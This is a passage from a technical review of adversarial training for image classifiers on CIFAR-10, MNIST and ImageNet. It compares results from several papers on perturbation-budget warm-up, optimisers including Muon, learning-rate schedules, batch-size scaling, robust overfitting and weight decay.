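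Single-step training can fail differently at large budgets. Teymourian and colleagues trained several single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. MultiGrad had 74.9% clean accuracy but 0.0% accuracy under PGD-10, while N-FGSM had 61.2% and 29.2%, respectively. MultiGrad's result suggests catastrophic overfitting rather than collapse to a single class.

### Fine-tuning networks that are not robust

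Recent work has found warm-up useful at smaller budgets. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to adapt networks pretrained on clean images to new datasets. With a fixed budget, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. At 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech (varied objects), around epoch 25 on a dataset of cars, and after epoch 30 on one of aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

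Their schedule keeps the budget at zero for the early epochs and then raises it linearly to the target. The table gives some of their results at a budget of 4/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Network and dataset | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cars | 4.2% / 2.9% | 70.0% / 19.3% |
| ViT, aircraft | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% |
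| Swin, cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% |
| Swin, Caltech | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech | 67.5% / 40.0% | 76.6% / 34.7% |

Across six networks and five datasets, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases and robust accuracy in 21. The largest gains came where training at a fixed budget had failed. Where fixed-budget training had worked, the schedule mostly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, much as a smaller training budget would. Whether a budget is large therefore depends on the network, its starting weights and the task.

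Raising the budget gradually does not always help, even where training is unstable. *FrameShield* (2025) trains a detector of unusual events in video, and fixed budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 made its training unstable. Raising the budget linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255 did not significantly improve on a fixed budget.

### Results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues found that warming up either the perturbation budget or the learning rate had almost no effect at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They increased each linearly from zero over the number of epochs shown.

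| Warm-up | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 48.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| Budget, 10 epochs | 82.6% | 48.4% | 86.7% | 51.9% |
| Budget, 15 epochs | 82.8% | 48.2% | 86.4% | 52.1% |
| Budget, 20 epochs | 82.8% | 48.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Learning rate, 10 epochs | 82.5% | 48.3% | 86.4% | 52.0% |
| Learning rate, 15 epochs | 82.6% | 48.1% | 86.6% | 52.1% |
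| Learning rate, 20 epochs | 82.3% | 48.4% | 86.4% | 51.8% |

All twelve AutoAttack results with warm-up are lower than the same network's result without it, by at most half a point. Each network has only one run without warm-up, so that run may have scored high by chance.

Liu and colleagues did find a gain at 8/255. For their ResNet-18, accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss rose from 42.7% with a fixed budget to 43.8% with the cosine schedule and 44.3% with the linear one. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. For their VGG network, the gain under the same attack was less than half a point, but clean accuracy rose by three to five points.

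Both groups trained at 8/255, so budget size cannot explain this disagreement. It does explain why warm-up matters much more in Ding's experiments at 24/255, where only the budget changed.

Network size may help explain the difference between Liu's and Pang's results. Liu's ResNet-18 seems to have been half the standard width, and narrow networks need warm-up more. Neither of Pang's two networks benefited from warm-up, although one has about four times as many weights as the other. Both may be large enough to train easily at 8/255.

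The schedules also differ in length. Liu's budget rose for half of the training run and Pang's for less than a fifth. But Ding's rose for about a third, and at 8/255 the schedule lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a longer rise does not seem to be enough.

The choice of checkpoint is a more likely reason, though this is an inference nobody has tested directly. Liu and colleagues reported results for the final network after 200 epochs, while Pang and Ding chose a checkpoint by its robustness during training. Robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training, especially after the learning rate drops. The learning rate for Liu's ResNet-18 first dropped at epoch 100, just as the schedule reached the full budget. By then, the network trained at a fixed budget had spent 100 epochs at 8/255, so it may have had more time to overfit.

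The scores fit this explanation. Liu's ResNet-18 with a fixed budget had 45.0% accuracy under PGD-10, while Pang's had 53.6% under a PGD-10 attack with five starts. Width and weight decay also differed, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. A direct test would be to train with Liu's schedule and report accuracy at both the final and the best checkpoint. If the explanation is right, the gain at 8/255 would mostly disappear at the best checkpoint.

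### Periodic schedules and ensembles

Liu and colleagues also proposed repeating the schedule several times in one run. On CIFAR-10 they divided 200 epochs into periods of 100, 50 and 50 epochs and reset both the budget and the learning rate at the start of each. They saved the network at the end of each period and combined the three networks' predictions. They tested the same procedure with a fixed budget, which separates the effect of the budget schedule from that of the ensemble. The table gives accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

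| Network | One network, fixed budget | One network, linear schedule | Three networks, fixed budget | Three networks, linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.74% | 44.31% | 49.71% | 50.27% |
| VGG | 41.82% | 42.26% | 44.55% | 45.68% |

For ResNet-18, the full method gained 7.5 points over ordinary training, 7.0 of them without any change to the budget. For VGG, it gained 3.9 points, 2.7 of them without any change to the budget. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining three networks and resetting the learning rate. The method takes no more compute to train, but it needs three networks instead of one to classify each image.

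### Warming up the learning rate or the attack

Learning-rate warm-up also makes the start of training gentler, but it only shortens the first updates and leaves the loss unchanged. A small initial perturbation budget changes the loss, making it much easier to minimize early in training.

Liu and colleagues compared budget warm-up with learning-rate warm-up on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. For learning-rate warm-up, they raised the rate from zero to 0.0001, 0.0003 or 0.001 over the first ten epochs, and ran each setting five times. At 0.0001 the results were worse than with budget warm-up. At the two higher rates the results varied widely, and some runs failed to converge. The setup gave budget warm-up some advantage, since the budget took 50 to 61 epochs to reach its target and the learning rate took ten.

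A third option is to keep the budget fixed and make the attack more thorough as training goes on. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), the training attack comes closer to the worst image within the budget in later epochs. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) uses a similar curriculum to save time on CIFAR-10, with an attack that skips some computation early in training and less later. Robust accuracy lagged at first but caught up with ordinary PGD training by the end. So weak early attacks can save compute without reducing the network's final robustness, but they did not improve it.

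### A separate budget for each image

A shared schedule gives every image the same budget at a given moment, though some images are much closer to being misclassified than others. If the margin explanation is right, the best budget for an image is its own margin. This is the idea behind MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, the method that Ding and colleagues proposed. For each batch, it works as follows:

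1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those that it misclassifies.
2. Run PGD on each correctly classified image, using the margin recorded for it in the previous epoch as the budget.
3. Search along the line from the original image through the altered one, using ten bisection steps, for the point where the network's answer changes. The distance to that point is the new estimate of the margin.
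4. Train on the image at that point if the margin is below a set cap. Train on misclassified images without altering them.

The full loss also includes a term for all the clean images, with a third of the total weight. Without this term, the loss became very flat around each image, which made PGD less effective. With a cap of 32/255, a network trained without the term had 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 under direct attacks. Its accuracy fell to 46.3% when Ding and colleagues also attacked it with images made to fool other networks. Including the clean term reduced this 7.4-point drop to 3.0 points.

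MMA is much less sensitive to its cap than ordinary training is to its fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered MMA's clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4% and raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.4% to 47.2%. Ordinary training reached 77.9% clean accuracy with a budget of 12/255 and collapsed completely at 32/255.

MMA's individual budgets improved on a shared schedule on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. On MNIST, MMA with a cap of 0.45 reached about 85% robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.4, while a shared linear rise to 0.45 reached 87.3%. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image. On CIFAR-10, a shared rise to 8/255 gave similar clean accuracy to MMA with a cap of 32/255. At a test budget of 16/255, however, the shared rise reached 12.2% and MMA reached 18.9%. TRADES, which uses a single fixed budget, matched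 MMA's clean accuracy, came within a point of it at 16/255 and beat it by almost six points at 8/255.

Budgets set for individual images also do not always need to start small. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) uses a warm-up phase in which every image has the same budget, then lets the budgets vary by image. On CIFAR-100, this phase raised a WideResNet's accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 13.7% to 24.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.5% to 68.8%.

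Two methods from 2026 also vary the budget. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* replaces the fixed budget of 8/255 with one that depends on how each image ranks by the network's confidence. *Taming the Long Tail*, which addresses datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others, sets a budget for each class and raises it linearly from zero over the first part of training. Its argument for the gradual increase resembles Liu's: the network changes fastest early in training, and a small budget at that stage limits how far the altered images can shift between updates.

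## Optimiser, learning rate and batch size

After the attack has altered a batch of images, the optimiser updates the model's weights to lower the loss on those images. The size of the update depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, and the batch size affects how noisy the update is.

### SGD with momentum and Adam

SGD with momentum keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients for each weight w. With g for the current gradient and η for the learning rate, each update is

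m ← 0.9m + g, then w ← w − ηm

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and of its square (v), and divides one by the root of the other:

w ← w − η · m / √v

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude, which largely cancels the gradient's size. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has 0.001. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves them by 0.01 and 0.0001 per update, while Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 moves both by about 0.0001. A learning rate that suits one optimiser is therefore a poor guide to the right rate for the other.

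On MNIST, Ding and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Neither group reported a comparison with SGD on that dataset, so the choice looks more like a convention than a finding. Adam is still a plausible choice, because Liu and colleagues found that a large perturbation budget makes the gradients small early in training, and Adam's updates do not shrink with the gradient.

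On CIFAR-10, most researchers use SGD with a momentum of 0.9, which was already the usual choice for training residual networks on clean images. The choice of optimiser may depend on the architecture as much as the dataset, since Liu and colleagues used Adam for their VGG network on CIFAR-10.

### Optimisers compared on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues trained the same two networks with six optimisers, including Nesterov momentum, AdamW and two versions of gradient centralisation. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. AdamW is Adam with the weight decay applied directly to the weights instead of through the gradient. Gradient centralisation subtracts the mean from each filter's gradient.

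| Optimiser | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.5% | 48.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.8% | 48.2% | 86.8% | 51.9% |
| SGD, centralised gradients (GC) | 82.8% | 48.3% | 86.7% | 51.8% |
| SGD, centralised gradients (GCC) | 82.9% | 48.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Adam | 83.2% | 44.0% | 81.0% | 46.5% |
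| AdamW | 81.7% | 42.4% | 80.7% | 45.8% |

The four versions of SGD give nearly the same robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues repeated their TRADES training on WRN-34-10 five times, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.1 to 0.2 points, so gaps of up to half a point between single runs could easily be chance. Adam and AdamW are four to six points lower, a gap far too large to be chance.

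The comparison is much weaker evidence about Adam in general. Pang and colleagues ran Adam and AdamW at a single learning rate, 0.0001, with the schedule they used for SGD, which holds the rate constant for the first 100 of 110 epochs and then cuts it twice. They limited their conclusion to such schedules. On WRN-34-10, Adam's clean accuracy was also five points lower than SGD's, which suggests the settings suited it badly. On ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was slightly higher than SGD's, so poor training overall cannot be the whole explanation.

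Weight decay may account for much of AdamW's deficit. AdamW shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the weight decay at every update. SGD adds the decay to the gradient, so it accumulates in m like any steady gradient, and a momentum of 0.9 makes the shrinkage ten times as large. If Pang and colleagues kept their default weight decay of 0.0005, the two optimisers compare as follows over the roughly 39,000 updates before the first cut in the rate:

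| Optimiser | Shrinkage per update | Total shrinkage without any gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 | 0.0005 | more than 99.99% |
| AdamW, rate 0.0001 | 0.00000005 | 0.2% |

AdamW therefore ran with almost no weight decay. Lowering the weight decay to 0.0001 with SGD reduced the same WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.4%, close to AdamW's 45.8%. A fair test would tune the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser. The argument does not directly apply to plain Adam, which adds the decay to the gradient before dividing by √v.

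*Generalist++* (2025) trains separate networks for clean images and for each type of attack, then combines them. Using Adam for the clean network and SGD for the others gave the best clean accuracy with similar robustness. Switching the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks to Adam significantly lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adam's learning rate again started at 0.0001 and followed a schedule of sudden cuts, so this experiment too confirms only that Adam does worse at those settings, not that it does worse when tuned.

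### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. An ordinary update usually has a few large singular values and many small ones. The accumulated gradient can be written as M = PΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Muon uses PVᵀ as the update, so all its singular values are 1. In practice, it approximates PVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

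*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why Muon might help robustness. Each layer can amplify a change to the image by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of its weights. Muon's updates have a largest singular value of about 1, so with a weight decay of λ they cannot push the weights' largest singular value above about 1/λ, unless it started higher. At the weight decay used in the experiments, 0.0005, this ceiling is about 2,000 for each layer. That is probably far too high to constrain a real network, and Yan and colleagues do not present it as a tight guarantee, so the experiments are better evidence than this argument.

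A PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, was trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ten-step Auto-PGD. The table gives results for training and testing at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Optimiser | Best checkpoint, clean | Best checkpoint, robust | Last checkpoint, clean | Last checkpoint, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| AdamW | 65.2% | 39.6% | 69.2% | 38.6% |
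| Muon | 78.0% | 43.9% | 85.7% | 43.7% |

SGD's best checkpoint has two points more robust accuracy than Muon's, but its last checkpoint has two points less. Muon loses almost no robust accuracy late in training, while its clean accuracy keeps rising. Its final network has seven points more clean accuracy than SGD's best checkpoint and two points less robust accuracy, so the choice between them depends on which accuracy matters more for the application.

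Muon did better on a larger network, WRN-34-10, where Yan and colleagues found that it had the highest union accuracy, which requires a network to withstand attacks under three different limits on the perturbation. On vision transformers, Muon was behind SGD but ahead of AdamW. SGD was also better on ImageNet, and Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon is sensitive to the learning rate at that scale.

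AdamW is six points behind SGD here, as it was in Pang's experiment on ResNet-18, but this time it also lost 13 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that it trained poorly in general. The paper gives one initial learning rate, 1.0, for all convolutional networks, which is ten times the usual rate for SGD and would be extreme for AdamW. It does not report whether each optimiser had its own tuned rate. As of 2026, SGD with momentum remains a sound default for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Muon is a credible alternative, and a well-tuned AdamW is still largely untested.

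### The size of the learning rate on MNIST

Two studies reached different conclusions about how much the learning rate matters on MNIST. In initial experiments, Ding and colleagues saw "no noticeable differences" between several starting rates for Adam, which they list as 0.0001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1. One 0.001 was probably meant to be 0.01. Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.4 at several constant rates and found that high rates could make training diverge. With a fixed budget, a rate of 0.0001 gave the best result.

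The perturbation budget is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Network size cannot explain it, because both groups used a LeNet with the same layer sizes. Ding and colleagues do not give the budget for their initial experiments, but their MNIST budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.45. Liu's analysis implies that gradients change more abruptly as the budget grows, so a learning rate that works at 0.1 or 0.2 could fail at 0.4. This would also fit the failures of Shaeiri and colleagues at large fixed budgets with a default rate of 0.001, although changing the rate helped them little.

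Two other differences could also hide a failure in Ding's experiments. Ding and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run, whereas Liu and colleagues reported results after 100 epochs, so Ding's results would not show if a run worked at first and diverged later. Ding's initial experiments may also have included MMA training, whose budgets for individual images start at 0.1 on MNIST. That would make early training easier, much as budget warm-up does.

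Even so, the result at 0.1 is hard to believe. Adam's first update moves every weight that has a gradient by almost exactly the learning rate. The hidden layer in these networks has 3,136 inputs, and common initialisation schemes give such a layer weights of about 0.02, so a first step of 0.1 would be several times larger than the weights. For training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 or more, 0.0001 is a sensible starting rate, and both groups used it for their main results. Learning-rate warm-up did not make higher rates reliable in Liu's experiments.

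### The size of the learning rate on CIFAR-10

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) report more detailed measurements for CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a PreActResNet-18 with SGD and varied the starting learning rate, the rate after the first cut, and the epoch of that cut, one at a time. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at the best checkpoint, converted from their error rates. The baseline, which starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 100, reached 53.3%.

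| Setting changed | Robust accuracy at each value |
|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.06: 52.6%; 0.08: 53.3%; 0.3: 51.3%; 0.5: 49.0% |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006: 54.0%; 0.008: 53.9%; 0.03: 52.2%; 0.05: 50.7% |
| Epoch of the cut | 60: 52.6%; 70: 52.7%; 80: 53.1%; 90: 52.7% |

Varying the starting learning rate from 0.06 to 0.1 has little effect, but raising it to 0.5 lowers accuracy by more than four points. The rate after the cut matters nearly as much, and accuracy rises steadily as that rate falls from 0.05 to 0.006. This trend holds across five runs, which makes it more convincing than any single difference in the table. Moving the cut earlier lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points and shortens training by up to 40 epochs.

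These figures seem to conflict with those of Ding and colleagues, who tried starting rates of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and kept 0.3, a rate at which Rice lost two points. Different weight decays may explain this, although the networks and schedules also differed. Rice used 0.0005 and Ding 0.0002. With a momentum of 0.9, Ding's rate of 0.3 shrinks the weights by 0.06% per update, close to the 0.05% of Rice's baseline. At the same rate, Rice's weight decay would shrink them by 0.15%. This possible interaction is a good reason not to combine one recipe's learning rate with another's weight decay.

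### Schedule shapes

Rice and colleagues also compared five ways of lowering the rate over a training run, again with PGD training and a PreActResNet-18.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 | 200 |
| Multiple decay | 0.1, reduced by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 to epoch 100, then a straight fall to 0.01 at epoch 150 | 200 |
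| Cyclic | rises from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then falls to 0 | 200 |
| Cosine | falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 |

The step schedule produced the best checkpoint of the five schedules. Rice and colleagues plotted the results for the other four but didn't give the numbers, so the exact gaps are unknown. They also chose each schedule's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours schedules whose accuracy fluctuates.

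Their explanation is that a sudden cut improves accuracy sharply, while a smoother schedule spreads the improvement over many epochs. Robust accuracy on test images starts to fall soon after the rate drops, so under a smooth schedule the decline begins before the network has gained the full benefit of a low rate. The step schedule cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100. The cosine schedule reaches 0.01 at about epoch 159, and the cyclic schedule reaches it at epoch 194, so the cyclic schedule's best checkpoint came near the end of the run.

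Late improvement is an advantage in short runs because the final network is then close to the best one. Rice and colleagues trained a network with single-step attacks for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule, and its final accuracy under PGD was 46.8%. The step schedule reached 46.3% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run, so the cyclic schedule matched it in a quarter of the epochs and without checkpoint selection. However, too few epochs left the network undertrained, and too many brought back the decline. With PGD training, a 300-epoch cycle did worse than a 200-epoch one.

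Recent papers use both step and cosine schedules. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and divides it by ten halfway and three quarters of the way through training. *Does simple trump complex?* uses cosine annealing down to 0.001. Neither paper compares schedules, so Rice's 2020 experiment remains the most direct evidence on them. That experiment covers one small network at one weight decay.

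### Batch size and the linear scaling rule

A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy by averaging it over more images, and it uses parallel hardware more efficiently. It also means fewer updates per epoch. The linear scaling rule compensates for this by increasing the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

If the batch size is multiplied by k, multiplying the learning rate by k should keep the total weight change about the same. Suppose the optimiser takes k steps at rate η, using batches with gradients g₁ to gₖ. If the weights barely change during these steps, the total update is η(g₁ + … + gₖ). A single batch containing all those images has the average gradient, (g₁ + … + gₖ)/k, so one step at rate kη gives the same update. In adversarial training, the altered images also change with the weights, so the approximation may be rougher than in ordinary training.

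Pang and colleagues use a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1 by default. For a batch size of 512, k is 512/128 = 4, so the scaled learning rate is 0.4. They tested this scaling rule at three other batch sizes, training for 110 epochs each time. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

| Batch size | Updates | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
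|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86,000 | 51.3% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 43,000 | 53.6% | same run | 56.6% | same run |
| 256 | 21,500 | 52.2% | 52.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| 512 | 10,700 | 50.7% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 55.5% |

With the learning rate left at 0.1, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowers WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by 6.4 points, and scaling the rate recovers 5.3 of them. The loss does not show up in clean accuracy, which was 86.1% at batch size 128 and 86.3% at 512 with the unscaled rate. On ResNet-18, the scaled run at 512 scored almost a point higher than the one at 256, so differences of that size are probably noise.

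Every run used the same number of epochs, so training with a batch size of 512 made a quarter as many updates as training with a batch size of 128. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the remaining 1.1-point loss comes from the larger batch or the smaller number of updates. Separating the two would require a 440-epoch run at batch size 512, which would process four times as many images.

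With fewer updates at the same learning rate, the weights also decay less over the whole run, which may explain most of the accuracy lost at the unscaled rate. At a given momentum, the total decay is proportional to the product of the learning rate, the weight decay coefficient and the number of updates. The table compares Pang's unscaled runs at larger batch sizes with runs in which only the weight decay coefficient changed, all on WRN-34-10 at a learning rate of 0.1.

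| Batch size | Weight decay | Total decay, relative to the default | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 49.5% |
| 512 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 50.2% |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 52.1% |
| 256 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 52.9% |
| 128 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 56.6% |

Robust accuracy rises with total decay, whether the change comes from the batch size or the weight decay setting. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size restores the default total, which would explain why it recovers most of the lost robust accuracy. The batch size of 64 fits this explanation less well, since scaling its learning rate also restores the default total but leaves robust accuracy 1.7 points below that of batch size 128. Training with a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.002 would test the explanation directly. If it is right, robust accuracy should recover without any change to the learning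 rate.

Pang and colleagues measured the effect of batch size only with PGD-10. These gains also need checking under AutoAttack, because batch size and learning rate can affect gradient masking. Until then, the safest choice on CIFAR-10 is a batch size of 128 with a learning rate of 0.1, and larger batches should have the learning rate scaled with them.

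## Robust overfitting, stopping time and weight decay

Most of the CIFAR-10 accuracies quoted so far come from the best checkpoint of a run, which is often not the last one. After a certain epoch, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images falls. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting in 2020. The simplest remedy is to stop training before this happens, and several other settings, including weight decay, seem to help partly by delaying it.

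### The course of a training run

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with a WideResNet of width 10, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point over the same period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the drop.

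Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, tracked the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 on training and test images. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, and on training images it was about 60% around that time. By epoch 200 it had risen to 84% on training images and fallen to 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below ten points.

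Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with other datasets and training methods. SVHN, in the table below, is a dataset of house-number photos.

| Dataset and training method | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, single step | 8/255 | 46.3% | 40.2% | 6.1 |
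| CIFAR-100, PGD | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN, PGD | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet result is the least certain, because the final accuracy varied by about nine points between epochs. On CIFAR-10, the fall was only 2.7 points under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* compares ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that overfitting is mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets.

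The learning rate seems to control when robust test accuracy starts to fall. On CIFAR-10, the fall began after the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started at 0.01, it began before the rate was reduced at all. They suggest that overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN run started below it.

Changing the network's size does not prevent the fall in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths, and every one was less robust at the end than at its best checkpoint. Wider networks were still more robust at both points. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%.

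Robust overfitting is harder to detect than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. During robust overfitting, however, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and the decline appears only on new images.

### Stopping on held-out images

To decide when to stop training, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They measured robust accuracy on these images during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest value. With a PreActResNet-18, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

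A sample of 1,000 images is small but sufficient for choosing a checkpoint. Checkpoints near the peak have similar robust accuracy, so picking the wrong one of them makes little difference. The later fall in robust accuracy is about five times the sampling error, which is large enough to detect. Attacking 1,000 images after each epoch adds about 2% to the computation of an epoch that attacks the other 49,000 with the same number of steps.

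The rule for choosing a checkpoint has to use robust accuracy on held-out images. Clean accuracy often rises after held-out robust accuracy peaks, as does robust accuracy on the training images, so choosing by either would give a checkpoint that is too late. The run also has to continue past the first learning-rate cut, since the peak comes just after it.

With early stopping, plain PGD training has a robust error on CIFAR-10 one to two percentage points lower than TRADES. Under the attack from the TRADES code, the errors were 42.3% for PGD training and 43.4% for TRADES. The 2019 TRADES paper reported the same 43.4%, which many took as a clear improvement over PGD training. Under the slightly stronger attack used by Rice and colleagues, the errors were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. Their 43.2% is not directly comparable with the 43.4% in the TRADES paper because the attacks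 differ.

The TRADES result depended on early stopping. The original code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops training one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its error rose to 50.6%.

TRADES may still have a small advantage when both methods stop early. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used held-out images to choose checkpoints for both methods. They tested with Auto-PGD and a strong targeted attack, which together agree with AutoAttack to within 0.1 points. A WRN-28-10 reached 51.9% robust accuracy with TRADES and 50.8% with PGD training. The two methods therefore differ by about a point in either direction, much less than the accuracy lost by stopping too late.

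Lengthening the whole schedule also helps only up to a point. Gowal and colleagues trained models for 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs, moving the learning-rate cuts in proportion, and got robust accuracies of 47.3%, 49.9%, 50.8% and 50.2%. When they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data, longer training helped up to 400 epochs, which gave 58.4%, but 800 epochs still did worse, at 57.0%.

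### Proposed causes

Wu, Xia and Wang linked robust overfitting to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. They moved a network's weights by varying amounts in a random direction, generated new adversarial images at each point, and recorded the loss. Up to the best epoch, the loss changed little as the weights moved. In later epochs it rose more steeply, while the gap between training and test robustness widened. Earlier researchers had missed this link because they reused adversarial images made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss at the moved weights.

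The link does not establish whether a flat loss causes a small gap or the reverse, and a flat loss does not guarantee robustness. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, PGD training with early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. They attribute the lower accuracy to stopping around epoch 100, when the network still classified only 60% of attacked training images correctly.

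Other explanations concern the data. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust classifier takes more images than learning an ordinary one, which would make memorising a small training set more harmful. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies training in which the attacker may shift the whole distribution of training images by a limited amount. Networks trained this way also overfit, which the paper attributes to statistical error, the difference between a finite sample and the population it comes from. To reduce the overfitting, it adds protection against this error to the training objective.

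*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead attributes robust overfitting to a change in the features the network learns. Some features help to recognise several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. The paper argues that the network uses these shared features up to its best checkpoint, and that further training replaces them with features specific to one class, which lower the training loss further but work less well on new images.

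These explanations may describe different aspects of the same process, and none is conclusive. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training. It lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as key factors, and reports that early stopping and weight averaging help only partly. Robust overfitting also still occurs in recent experiments, such as the SGD runs in Yan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of optimisers.

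### The size of the weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w is the vector of all the weights and ‖w‖ is its length. The gradient of this penalty is λw. A larger λ should make it harder for the network to memorise individual images.

Pang and colleagues varied λ on a WRN-34-10 and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy in each run. Gowal and colleagues varied it over a wider range on a WRN-28-10. The last column uses their combination of strong attacks.

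| Weight decay | Pang, clean | Pang, PGD-10 | Pang, AutoAttack | Gowal, clean | Gowal, strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 78.7% | 45.7% |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 85.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 50.7% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% | – | – |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 84.9% | 50.8% |
| 0.001 | – | – | – | 85.2% | 50.4% |
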